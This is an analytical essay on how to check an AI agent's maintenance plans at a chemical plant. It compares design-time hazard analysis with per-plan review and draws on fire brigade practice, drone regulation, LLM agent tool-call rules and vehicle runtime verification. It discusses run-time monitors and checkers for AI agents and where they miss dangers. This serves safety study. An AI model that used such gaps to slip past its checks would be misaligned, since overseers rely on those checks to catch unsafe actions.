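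The claim about cost is plausible for vehicles in open traffic, but the owner of a chemical plant can probably afford even a worst-case measure such as the second relief valves. The people making the claim also develop run-time methods, and they compare those methods with the strictest design-time analysis rather than with rules that apply only in named contexts.

### A full analysis of one plan

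A full per-plan analysis would cover the plan's intended effect, the current state of the plant, possible deviations at each step, other work in progress and how each step could be reversed, and would end in a verdict. There are narrower precedents, such as automated cars that verify a planned trajectory before following it. Ertle's *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (2013) describes a robot that predicts the situations its actions could lead to and assesses their risks before choosing. Ertle was particularly concerned with how the objects a robot is handling affect other objects nearby, which is similar to the problem with pump 17's valve.

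The analysis of pump 17's plan could go as follows, with some further invented details. The intended effect is to return the pump to service with a new seal and a tested relief valve, and to leave the rest of the plant unchanged. The agent didn't mention the rest of the plant in its seven steps, so the reviewer has to add that part of the intended effect.

The reviewer notes the source and age of each fact about the current state. A sensor reading from a few seconds ago shows that pump 18 is running. The fitters' log from last week shows a hose from pump 18 to the short pipe that holds pump 17's relief valve. The hose joins on pump 17's side of the isolation valves, and its own hand valve is open.

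Applying seven guide words to seven steps gives 49 deviations. At the rate Bridges and Massello report, 15 to 20 deviations an hour, a human team would need about three hours to analyse them. The agent would write more than 200 further plans in that time. Most of the deviations do not matter. The table shows one deviation for each step where one might matter.

| Step | Deviation | Consequence today | How to reverse the step |
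|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the pump | "Part of": the hose stays open | Liquid from pump 18 still reaches pump 17 | Reopen the valves, in a minute |
| 2. Drain it | "Less of": the casing refills through the hose | Liquid sprays the fitter who opens the pump | Refill the casing, in 20 minutes |
| 3. Remove the relief valve | "As well as": pump 18 loses its protection too | A blockage bursts pump 18's casing | Refit the valve, unless the workshop has taken it apart |
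| 4. Replace the seal | "Other than": the fitter uses a seal meant for another liquid | The pump leaks after the restart | Fit another seal, in two hours |
| 5. Refit the relief valve | "None of": the valve fails its test and stays off | Both pumps stay without protection | Remove the valve again |
| 6. Open the isolation valves | "Reverse": they open before the relief valve is back | Liquid escapes from the open pipe | Close them; nobody can undo the spill |
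| 7. Restart the pump | "Other than": someone starts the wrong pump | A pump starts while people are working on it | Stop it, in seconds |

The first three rows conflict. If the fitters leave the hose open, liquid from pump 18 will spray whoever opens pump 17. If they close it, pump 18 loses its relief valve at step one. Leaving the valve test out of the plan wouldn't help, because the fitters would still have to close the hose before replacing the seal. The reviewer therefore considers stopping pump 18 first.

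Stopping pump 18 now would leave a reactor short of cooling. A crew has taken pump 19 apart and will not finish until about four o'clock, and pump 18 is supplying cooling water for both in the meantime. A design team could have foreseen the shared valve, but nobody could have known months ahead that pump 18 would have to keep running until four o'clock today.

The last column shows that the fitters can easily abandon the job until the end of step two. After that they depend on the workshop, so they should have a spare relief valve ready before starting step three.

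The reviewer sends the plan back for revision. The new plan should be to wait until pump 19 is running, then stop pump 18, close the hose and release the pressure in it before anyone opens pump 17. Pump 18 must stay off until a working relief valve is in place and the hose is open again. The reviewer doesn't need to calculate the pressure at which the casing would burst, because the answer would not change this decision. Rushby makes the same point about faults in jet engines. The only possible responses are to do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher, so a diagnosis needs only enough detail to choose between them.

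### When the model of the plant is wrong

The reviewer worked out what could happen from a model of the plant and a set of readings, and either may be wrong. Suppose the log shows the hose as closed when it is open, so that one of the 17 observed facts is false. The true state is then not among the eight that the reviewer considers, and even a correct analysis of those eight doesn't show that the plan is safe in the true one. A design team that had covered all million combinations would have included the true state. Narrowing the set of states makes the analysis easier but more dependent on the readings. If nobody thought of temporary hoses, the hose's state isn't among the twenty facts, and neither analysis covers it.

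Rushby handles bad readings by having each sensor report a range that must contain the true value if the sensor is working. The sensor widens the range in difficult conditions. Software can then combine the ranges from 2f + 1 sensors correctly even if f of them are faulty, so three sensors can tolerate one fault. The reviewer of a plan can similarly treat a fact as unknown if its reading is doubtful. If three of the 17 readings are doubtful, B grows from eight states to 64, still far fewer than a million.

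Schneider and colleagues want to treat uncertain perception in the same way, by assuming a higher risk and leaving larger margins. They acknowledge that the uncertainty is often high enough to make the system intervene too frequently, though combining readings over time can help. If the uncertainty is too high, the reviewer must again make the worst-case assumptions that per-plan analysis was supposed to avoid.

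Monitoring also misses some false assumptions. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly because a unit supplying flight data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and its restart program allowed for only one. Rushby concedes that software could not have monitored this assumption directly, because it can't always detect which components are faulty. Rushby instead suggests looking for behaviour that differs from anything engineers saw in testing, although harmless situations they never tested could then also set off an alarm.

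Looking only a short way ahead is risky for maintenance too. If pump 17's job takes five hours and the reviewer looks only two hours ahead, the analysis could end at a point in the job when the relief valve is still on a workshop bench. Robot planners sometimes assume that conditions will be favourable, monitor what happens and replan if the assumption proves wrong. That works poorly for fitters halfway through a job they can't easily reverse.

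Finding dangers that are missing from the model is harder still. In *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, Trapp (2015) ranks ways of moving safety work to run time by ambition, from machines exchanging certificates that experts prepared in advance to software repeating the hazard analysis itself and identifying new hazards. Trapp considers the last option the most flexible but the least likely to win acceptance from safety authorities, and in 2015 knew of no significant research results that supported it. Safety analysis was then a creative process done in meetings of experts, though language models can now at least attempt it.

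More recent systems mostly assess known hazards in the current situation. *ReSonAte* (2021) builds its run-time risk model from a design-time hazard analysis. *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Haupt, 2025) derives safety rules for use on the road from an extended version of the usual analysis. Ertle's robot also starts with knowledge that people prepared. Ertle accepts that this knowledge may be incomplete and explores ways for the robot to learn more. Engineers therefore have less experience with the strongest form of per-plan analysis, in which the reviewer discovers something like the hose problem unprompted, than the vehicle research might suggest.

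### Who checks the checker?

Engineers need evidence that a verification tool's results are correct before they rely on it. Trapp warns that getting this evidence for run-time tools is sometimes harder than proving the safety of the system they check. *SINADRA* (2020), itself a proposal for run-time risk assessment, criticises existing approaches for lacking systematic assurance at design time.

A faulty checker can also create danger. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a violent upset when their displays went blank. Software had judged the aircraft's real roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second implausible and reset the display system. Similarly, a reviewer that wrongly blocked a plan to refit a relief valve would prolong the danger. In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) requires software for rare emergencies to work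 when the crew needs it and to introduce no new malfunctions.

Rushby answers the question of trust by arguing that engineers already rely on automated verification at design time, so they could rely on the same techniques at run time. The software could also produce a proof with each result. A separate, smaller program could check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it, so nobody would have to trust the software that produced it. But the proof would be about the model, so if the model left out the hose, a dangerous plan could still pass with a valid proof.

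Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a mathematical reply. They consider a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, and a channel B so simple that it may contain no design faults at all. Either can bring the system to safety. If p_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, then

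P(the system fails on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Engineers can't normally multiply the failure probabilities of two programs, because a situation that makes one fail is often difficult for the other. Here they can multiply A's failure probability by the probability that B has a fault, because B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the situation. If it has one, the worst possibility is that B fails whenever A does. The work grew out of the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which combines about 100,000 lines of software with a much simpler hard-wired backup.

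Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the pump agent's plans is dangerous, and that there is a 1% chance that its checker is imperfect. The bound is then one dangerous approval in every 100,000 plans, or about seven a year. This average combines a 99% chance that the checker lets no dangerous plan through with a 1% chance that it lets through as many as two a day. Littlewood and Rushby also note that assessors' beliefs about the two channels are generally not independent, so multiplying their best guesses may give the wrong answer.

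The argument works best for a checker that compares plans with a short list of known rules. Littlewood and Rushby assume that engineers have already defined the critical failures correctly, and only a very simple program can plausibly be perfect. A reviewer able to notice the hose, the conflict with pump 19 and the need for a spare valve would be far too complex for that. Schneider and colleagues similarly leave open whether safety measures for AI-based risk models can be as effective as those for conventional software, and would keep a conventional last line of defence. A complex reviewer could then add objections to a plan but could not approve one that the simple checker had rejected. Most of its mistakes would either cause delays or miss problems that would have been missed without it, except where the intervention itself was dangerous, as on Flight 903.

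## The case for doing both, with the first analysis supplying the checks

A checker simple enough to trust needs a short list of rules. In the layered approach, that list comes from the design team's hazard analysis, which can also supply limits or a risk model. If a plant ran a HAZOP before launch and then reviewed each plan without using the results, it would be doing both analyses but not layering them, because the reviewers would start over with each plan.

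### How fire brigades do it

British fire brigades have long managed risk in places that nobody can make safe in advance. The Home Office's guide for fire officers, *Dynamic management of risk at operational incidents* (1998), defines dynamic risk assessment as the continuous assessment of risk "in the rapidly changing circumstances of an operational incident", so that crews can put the necessary control measures in place. The incident commander and crews do this at the fire itself, and there are two slower levels of work above it. At the strategic level, the fire authority and the brigade's senior command set policy, priorities and resources. At the systematic level, brigade departments work out which hazards crews are likely to meet at each type of incident, and senior command responds with equipment, training and standard procedures.

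The commander works through a loop:

1. Evaluate the situation, the tasks and the people at risk.
2. Choose a way of working, starting from the procedures that the brigade has agreed in planning and training.
3. Judge whether the risks are proportional to the benefits. If they are, make sure that everyone understands the goals and safety measures, and proceed.
4. If they aren't, add controls, such as breathing apparatus or a safety officer, and judge again.
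5. If the risks still outweigh the benefits, do not proceed, and look for another way.

The slow analysis is used at step two. A commander outside a burning warehouse has no time to work out all the ways warehouse fires kill people. The departments have already done that, so the commander only has to judge whether their procedure suits this warehouse, and may add to it or abandon it. The brigade also decides in advance how much risk is worth taking. Firefighters may take a large, calculated risk with their own lives for people they can still save, a small risk for property they can still save, and no risk for what is already lost. Rushby would likewise have a committee make such decisions in advance.

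The Home Office warns commanders not to rely heavily on information prepared in advance, such as the risk cards on a fire engine, until someone has confirmed it at the scene. It also warns that one crew's actions can endanger another crew. For example, a crew needs permission to direct a water jet from an aerial ladder into a building while firefighters are inside. The jet may be safe under the ladder crew's own procedure, much as removing pump 17's relief valve looks safe to anyone who considers only pump 17.

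After the incident, an officer debriefs the crews, if possible before they leave, and records every near miss. The lessons go up through the departments to senior command, which revises the procedures, equipment and training. Crews have to report both standard methods that failed and improvised ones that worked.

*Assessing risk in dynamic situations* (Tissington and Flin, 2005) reviews the fire service's techniques for organisations that face changing risks in less dramatic settings. An AI agent's owner could copy most of the structure, but the guide contains no injury figures to show how well it works. The structure also depends on firefighters of every rank having the authority and the duty to act at once if they see a danger, whether or not a procedure covers it. Software that compares plans with rules can't do this, so safety depends more on the rules.

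### From a hazard analysis to a blocked email

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive such rules for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has tools to list events, change an event and send an email. In their example, which involves no attacker or faulty tool, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when there is already a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, the user agrees, and the agent mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

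In their version of STPA, the analysts first list the direct stakeholders, such as the user, and the indirect ones, such as the other people at a meeting. They write down what each stakeholder values and invert each value to get a loss. They then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements. Since software can't test a word like "promptly" or "essential", they turn each requirement into a more exact specification.

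| Loss | Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| The user's private information leaks | Emails about an event contain only its essential details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | An event's details are private to everyone who isn't attending it, and so is anything derived from them; no email may contain details that are private from its recipient |
| Attendees learn of a change too late | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about every change | One email to every attendee directly follows each change |

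Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so nothing about it may go into an email to him. To enforce this, the software only has to compare the recipient with the list of attendees and track where the text came from, whereas a second LLM checking the email would have to recognise that the title is embarrassing. The first specification restricts the flow of information, and the second restricts the order of tool calls. Together, they ensure that Bob hears about the new time without learning the reason.

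The translation isn't exact, however. If the user types the reason for the move into the description of the meeting with Bob and nobody labels it private, the first specification lets the text through because Bob is an attendee. The original requirement would have kept it out.

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four tiers:

- A blocklist stops unacceptable actions automatically, such as sending private data by email.
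- A mustlist makes certain actions compulsory, such as emailing each attendee after a change.
- An allowlist lets safe actions through without asking anyone, such as the first email to each attendee.
- Confirmation leaves ambiguous or high-stakes cases to the user, such as whether an email should include something private.

Developers can set the tiers more or less strictly. They could block every email once the agent has listed the user's events, or hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email. Confirmation is a simple form of escalation, and developers want it to be rare because people who get too many prompts stop paying attention to them.

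All this requires labels on the data and the tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard in which such labels are currently minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels that state what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a request for confirmation. Labels on a company's own tools are probably reliable, but a tool from an open market would need some form of certification.

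To test the idea, they modelled the agent in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model contains the tools, the messages with their labels, and conditions that define a hazard, such as private data reaching a tool that shouldn't have it. Alloy's analyser tries every possible run up to a fixed size. It quickly found runs that leaked private data, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants. The search could miss a leak that needs a longer run. The analyser also examines only the model, so it can't show that a real tool handles its data as its label implies.

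Doshi and colleagues present a feasibility study. They had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls, or measured how many risky interactions their process finds. They limit the proposal to agents with a specific task because they think precise safety requirements are too hard to state for a general-purpose agent. They also think an agent in a high-stakes setting may deserve very little autonomy or none. The pump agent's task is narrow enough for their method, but its stakes are much higher than a calendar agent's.

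The interception is feasible, since Soteria already does it. Writing and checking its rules took He and colleagues only a few hours in each of three domains, with 24, 33 and 41 formulas. But the rules came from existing policy documents, so that time doesn't include a hazard analysis.

### What to monitor, and where

A hazard analysis at design time can identify the information that a run-time rule needs, and the designers can then make sure that the system records it. Without that analysis, developers could still use generic rules, such as one that requires an approval before any deletion or payment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five such rules to recorded runs of an LLM agent. The recordings didn't include approvals, so the rules flagged every risky type of action. They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but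 also 29.3% of the harmless runs. In banking tasks, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%.

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) uses STPA to decide what to monitor and where. Its example is a car with automatic emergency braking. While the braking controller brakes, it sends a status signal of 1, 2 or 3 so that the speed controller will release the throttle. If the speed controller keeps accelerating, the car may get too close to whatever is ahead. The analysts found three possible causes and wrote a rule for each.

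| Cause | Rule for the monitor |
|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the status signal | If the status is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle is released |
| The signal arrives late | The time between data packets stays below a set limit |
| The braking controller doesn't update the signal | If the car is slowing faster than a set rate, the status isn't zero |

In one simulation, the status signal was corrupted at its source. The car accelerated and braked at the same time, and the gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The monitor on the speed controller raised no alarm because the controller was responding correctly to a false signal. The network monitor raised no alarm because the packets arrived on time. Only the monitor on the braking controller detected the fault, well before the gap became unsafe. In another simulation, malicious messages delayed the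 data, and the network monitor detected the problem much sooner than a monitor on the braking controller.

The pump agent's rule about shared relief valves relies on the fitters' log, so it has the same weakness as the monitor on the speed controller. A team that had thought of a missing log entry could add a second check on the pumps themselves. For example, if pump 17's pressure rises and falls with pump 18's while pump 17 is supposedly isolated, something must connect them.

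Gautham and colleagues based their simulated faults on the scenarios they had identified with STPA. The experiment therefore shows that the monitors can catch dangers the analysts foresaw, but not how many they overlooked. The same limit applies to other uses of the analysis, such as turning it into a bow-tie model, a diagram linking causes to consequences that software can use to recalculate risk.

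Monitoring rules can also come from a safety case, the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, go through the argument for a self-driving car and ask what could happen in operation to undermine each claim. For each such threat, they specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what value should trigger a response. For example, the claim that the car detects pedestrians well enough rests on test results, so the operator counts missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet, and the trigger is a rate 10% above the one in the tests. Other triggers include a camera that hasn't been calibrated for six months, a modified vehicle and an unapproved version of the software.

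A trigger doesn't necessarily mean the car is unsafe. In this example, the car did comfortably better in testing than the safety requirement, so a rate 10% worse would still meet it. After a trigger, somebody has to find out which parts of the argument no longer hold. They may be able to rebut the evidence, for instance if a second system also detects pedestrians. Otherwise they restrict where or how fast the cars may drive, or take the fleet off the road, and update the safety case. The method is systematic, but Hawkins and Ryan Conmy present only a simplified example and had not yet evaluated how well the resulting monitors work in operation.

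The pump agent's safety case would depend on claims such as "the electronic log lists every temporary connection". Fitters could test that claim by walking round part of the plant each week and comparing the pipes with the log. If they found one unlogged hose, the owner would have to reconsider every plan that had relied on the log. Most of these monitors test the design team's assumptions over weeks or months, whereas the checks on pump 17's plan have to finish before the plan is approved.

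### Two routes for a drone flight

European drone law similarly separates operations that somebody has already analysed from those that need their own analysis. This division applies to the "specific" category, which covers flights too risky for the simple rules on everyday drone use but not risky enough to need full certification. Transport Malta's *Specific Category Operations* describes the routes. If an operation fits a standard scenario that regulators have written in advance, the operator only declares that it will comply. If it fits a predefined risk assessment, the operator applies for authorisation with an operations manual and a completed table. If it fits neither, the operator must also assess the operation's risks and supply evidence. Some operators hold a certificate that lets them authorise certain operations themselves.

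The usual method for a full assessment is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The operator estimates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, adjusts for measures that reduce it, and combines the two estimates into a level from I to VI. *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), introduced the current version, SORA 2.5, after operators and national authorities asked for a clearer and simpler method. Up to level III, a declaration is usually enough evidence about the drone's design. At level IV, EASA must verify the design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate.

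EASA proposed amendments to the underlying regulations on 18 September 2026. Fred (2026) reports in *Réglementation européenne*, an article on a French drone news site, that they would lower the drone weight above which operators must register from 250 grams to 100. The amendments have no date yet for taking effect, and the changes Fred describes concern everyday drone use rather than the specific category.

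The standard scenarios come from the same method. According to an older SORA text from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, EASA would apply SORA to types of operation with known hazards and acceptable safeguards, to avoid repetitive individual approvals. Regulators therefore do the slow analysis once, and each operator checks whether its flights fit the result. This is close to studying a plan template and then comparing plans with it.

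The alternative can take far longer. According to a press release in sUAS News' *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain's First SAIL III Authorization* (2026), a Spanish operator and its partners worked for nearly a year to get a level III authorisation for deliveries over a city, beyond the pilot's sight. It was the first in Spain at that level, so later ones may be quicker. One authorisation can still cover many flights without a separate analysis of each, because the application form in EASA's *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions* asks for a start date, an end date and the intended locations. The pilot deals with the weather and any unexpected crowd on the day. Process plants go further by using permits to work, which authorise a single hazardous job.

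SORA 2.5 also shows how current facts can allow a worst-case assumption to be relaxed. Census maps record where people live, so they often show shopping streets and industrial areas as unpopulated. A national authority can correct this by assigning such places a high population density. An operator who wants to fly there at a quiet hour may then be able to claim a larger reduction in the risk rating than usual by assessing how many people are present. Similarly, the owner of the pumps could assume that every relief valve is shared until someone has checked the pipes that day.

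### What if the first analysis missed something?

A check derived from an analysis inherits the gaps in that analysis, which is the main objection to the layered approach. If the design team had thought only of restarts, for example, its software would pass pump 17's plan. If the team foresaw a share h of the dangers in dangerous plans, and the software catches a share c of the plans with those dangers, then

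coverage = h × c

If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, as assumed earlier, the pump agent writes 100 dangerous plans in 50 days. If h is 90% and c is 99%, the software catches about 89 of them and misses 11, and even perfect software would miss ten.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that the largest share of contributions concerned testing and the smallest concerned requirements. Soteria's rules were validated clause by clause, but He and colleagues still found wrong and missing rules when they audited their results. Those rules came from a written policy, and a design team looking for dangers that nobody has written down will probably miss more.

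*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) presents a system that compares proposed actions with policies and the system's live state. The paper contrasts this with rules from STPA, which require people to list hazards at design time. But somebody still has to write the policies, and they seem likely to leave larger gaps if they haven't searched for hazards. A better response may be to analyse the analysis itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps with hazard analysis, and finds dangers such as a report going out with unresolved validation errors. A specific point in the tool's code enforces each resulting principle. This can prevent some careless mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the hose.

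Supporters of layering can reply that escalation and feedback repair the gaps. Escalation sends a plan to a slower, deeper review, but something has to trigger it. If the software stops only plans that break a rule, a plan with an unforeseen danger passes. Many unforeseen dangers would lead to a delay instead if the software approved only plans that fall within the conditions the team studied. The drone rules work this second way, since an operation that fits no scenario needs its own assessment. For the pumps, the team could escalate any plan that involves equipment with a temporary connection, even if it can't say what might go wrong. That would catch pump 17's plan if the hose is in the log.

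Let e be the share of plans with unforeseen dangers that go to the deeper review, and r the share of those in which the reviewers find the danger. Then

coverage = h × c + (1 − h) × e × r

If half of the ten plans with unforeseen dangers are escalated and the reviewers find the danger in 60% of those, they catch three more, and the misses fall from 11 to 8. The improvement is worthwhile but modest, because what the design team overlooked also affects which plans are escalated. The reviewers also have to look beyond the team's rules, or they will catch almost none of these dangers.

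Feedback increases h over time. If a fitter notices that pump 18 has lost its protection, the team can add a rule that every later plan must follow. The pump agent's owner can do this by updating one checker, whereas a fire brigade has to retrain its crews after a debrief. Soteria also uses feedback to test its own assumptions automatically. It stops the run if a tool's result differs from what the designers said the tool would produce, because the check on the plan relied on that description.

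But feedback works only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. That is acceptable when the first sign of a problem is a near miss, as it often is in the fire service, but the first sign of a shared relief valve could be a burst casing. Owners can reduce this danger by escalating more plans in the agent's first months, while the rules are still new. They can't escalate many if people do the reviewing, because at about three hours per plan, a team could examine only two or three of the 2,000 in an eight-hour day.

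## Can a thorough check finish in time? Evidence from automated vehicles and robots

A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so there is no time for a long review of its next manoeuvre. Engineers have found two main ways to check a car's safety continuously while it drives. In one, software estimates the current risk from a model that people built before deployment. In the other, software tries to prove that a proposed motion won't cause a collision, and lets the car make only the motions that pass. Both kinds of check can finish in well under a second, but much of that speed comes from features of driving that many other plans don't share.

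### Estimating risk from a model built in advance

*ReSonAte* presents a risk estimator from Vanderbilt University that uses bow-tie diagrams, which engineers draw from their hazard analysis. A bow-tie diagram has threats on the left, a "top event" in the middle and consequences on the right, with barriers along the lines that connect them. The top event is the moment when the system loses control of the hazard. In the paper's self-driving car example, the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's lane. The top event occurs when the car approaches either of them too fast, and the consequence is a collision. The barrier before the top event is the neural network that drives the car from camera images, because it should slow the car in time. The barrier after the top event is radar-based emergency braking.

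To get the rate of a later event, software multiplies the rate of an earlier one by the chance that each barrier between them fails:

R(later event | s) = R(earlier event | s) × P(barrier 1 fails | s) × … × P(barrier n fails | s)

Here s is the current state, including the weather, any known faults and monitor readings. Suppose that a vehicle blocks the lane 0.1 times per hour, the network fails to slow the car 10% of the time, and emergency braking fails 5% of the time. The collision rate is then 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per hour, or one collision in 2,000 hours. If heavy rain disturbs the radar and emergency braking then fails 50% of the time, the rate rises to 0.005 per hour, or one collision in 200 hours. Only one number has changed, and software can repeat the multiplication almost instantly.

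The slow part is finding the probabilities, which the team did in advance by simulation. To measure how well the network slows the car behind another vehicle, they ran 300 simulated drives with varied weather and camera faults. If the network failed in k of the n drives under a given condition, they estimated its chance of failure there as (k + 1) / (n + 2), so 4 failures in 48 drives would give 10%. The network's success depends on seven readings. Six come from detectors for blurred or blocked images on three cameras, and the seventh is a score for how unfamiliar the images look. The six detector readings alone have 64 possible combinations, too many to measure properly in 300 drives. The team therefore measured the effect of each reading separately and combined the results, assuming the readings are independent.

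The formula also assumes that, in any given state, one barrier's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Rain that weakens both barriers causes no error if the state includes rain, but a shared cause missing from the model does. If an electrical fault disabled the cameras and the radar together in 1% of encounters, the collision rate in the example would be at least 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 an hour, twice the model's figure. Similarly, a bow-tie based on the plant's drawings would include pump 18's relief valve as a working barrier even while fitters were carrying the valve to the workshop.

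The team tested the estimates in 608 simulated runs and found a strong correlation between the estimated collision rate and the number of collisions. They also compared the estimates with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the true average of the same runs, which no design team could have known beforehand. The changing estimates still fitted the results slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7, which makes each run's outcome about 5% more probable on average. The estimates were too high when they exceeded one collision a minute.

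Collision data is easy to collect from a car that crashes almost every minute. The team acknowledges that collisions in a finished product would come from rare combinations of faults and conditions, which random simulation seldom produces. The correlation is therefore little evidence of how well the method would estimate the risk of a car that crashes once in several years.

The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds on average, excluding the monitors that supply the car's state. With the monitors running, each cycle of the car's software lengthened from 24 to 217 milliseconds, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel about three metres. Nearly all of the extra time was spent determining the car's state. The pump agent's checker would have the same problem, since multiplying a few probabilities takes very little time but a fitter could take all morning to find an unlogged hose.

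The team also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. When one thruster lost power after 45 seconds, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 once the vehicle had shifted work to its other thrusters. This preliminary result comes from a single run, so it shows that engineers can adapt the method to an underwater vehicle but not how accurate it would be there.

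In both examples, the software rates the vehicle's current situation rather than a plan. If the risk rises above a threshold, the car can stop or the underwater vehicle can surface. To rate the pump agent's plan the same way, software would have to predict the plant's state after each of the seven steps and apply the formula to each prediction. The Vanderbilt team left this kind of prediction to future work.

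### Verifying each motion before the car makes it

Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, do judge plans. In each planning cycle, which lasts a fraction of a second, their method works as follows:

1. A planner proposes a motion, usually by assuming that other road users will do the most likely thing. Any planner will do, including a neural network.
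2. For each road user nearby, software calculates every place it could legally be at each moment in the next few seconds.
3. The software finds the last point on the proposed motion from which the car could still avoid all of those places by braking or swerving.
4. From that point, it calculates a fail-safe trajectory. This must end in a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still where stopping is allowed.
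5. If all of this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed motion as far as that last point. If it fails, the car continues along the motion verified in the previous cycle, including its fail-safe ending.

The car starts out parked, which is safe. In every later cycle it has either a newly verified motion or the rest of one verified earlier, so it always has a safe motion to follow. This proof requires that the car execute only verified motions. It also assumes that the sensors detect other road users as soon as they come into view, and that those road users broadly follow the traffic rules. The method can allow for individual road users who break the rules, but it guarantees only that the car won't cause an accident, so the car could still be in one caused by someone else.

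The fail-safe trajectory also keeps the method from rejecting almost every proposed motion. The area that another car could legally occupy grows quickly, and after several seconds it may cover the whole road. If a proposed motion had to avoid that area throughout, few motions would pass in dense traffic. Pek and Althoff require only the beginning of the motion to be safe, provided that a fail-safe trajectory follows it. Rushby's suggestion that run-time software consider only the states it can reach from the present one works here partly because the software doesn't have to look very far ahead.

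Much of the mathematics is simple. To be able to stop behind a vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, the car needs a gap of at least

d = v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + vδ

where v is the car's speed, a its strongest braking and δ its reaction time, while v_b and a_b are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. In the driving experiments, the car could brake at 4 m/s² with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and the software assumed that other vehicles could brake at up to 5 m/s². Two vehicles travelling at 50 km/h would then need a gap of about nine metres. Pek and Althoff also plan braking and steering separately and replace curved constraints with straight lines, which gives problems that standard software can solve quickly.

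They ran 127 driving experiments in a BMW, using foam dummies and simulated traffic. In one, they replaced the normal planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated towards a foam car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front. The BMW stayed safe in all 127 experiments.

To test the software in denser traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a person driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times and ran the software on the recordings. On average, predicting where other road users could go took 20.1 milliseconds and planning the fail-safe trajectory took 16.1 milliseconds. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 verification attempts failed. Pek and Althoff examined these by hand and judged 47 of the rejections correct and 54 incorrect.

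| Reason for the rejection | Number | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Right |
| The data on the surroundings were very uncertain | 18 | Right |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped onto the road | 3 | Right |
| The software didn't know the right-of-way rules | 33 | Wrong |
| The software failed to find a fail-safe trajectory in a safe situation | 14 | Wrong |
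| Another vehicle drove off the map into a parking area | 7 | Wrong |

The count of 47 may be too high, because uncertain data don't show that a situation was dangerous. Even so, false alarms made up under 1% of all attempts, and the longest would have slowed the car by 30% for 1.75 seconds. At the same rate, the pump agent's checker would wrongly stop about 18 of the agent's 2,000 daily plans, and each stopped plan would wait for a person instead of for the next planning cycle.

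Forty of the 54 false alarms arose because the software lacked information about who had the right of way or where the road went. More computing time would not have supplied that information, so the software would still have predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the BMW's path. Only the other 14 came from the calculation itself, when a search failed. Pek and Althoff attribute those failures to numerical errors, so more time might not have helped there either.

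The drive produced no count of misses. Because a person was driving, it also doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had braked 54 times for no visible reason.

### Later work on cars

*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor that runs such checks on a small, predictable processor of the kind carmakers use for safety functions, separate from the computer that plans the car's motion. The supervisor took 1.1 milliseconds on average to judge a trajectory, and at most 1.2. On a desktop computer, it averaged 0.17 milliseconds but once took 1.5. The slower processor is the better choice for safety because engineers can rely on its maximum time.

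The supervisor also measures the time since the last acceptable trajectory arrived. If the planner crashes, a checker will have no dangerous trajectory to reject, but the car will soon be driving on old information. Moller and colleagues cite a benchmark requiring automated vehicles to respond within 100 milliseconds.

However, this supervisor checks much less than the software in the BMW. It tests whether a trajectory exceeds the car's limits on acceleration and turning, and scores how plausible the trajectory looks, for instance by its distance from the intended route. It doesn't yet check for obstacles or have a fallback, partly because the processor has too little computing power for a full collision check. The researchers tested it on recorded trajectories. The 1.1 milliseconds therefore show how fast a shallow check can run on car-grade hardware, and a full check has yet to reach that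 speed on such hardware.

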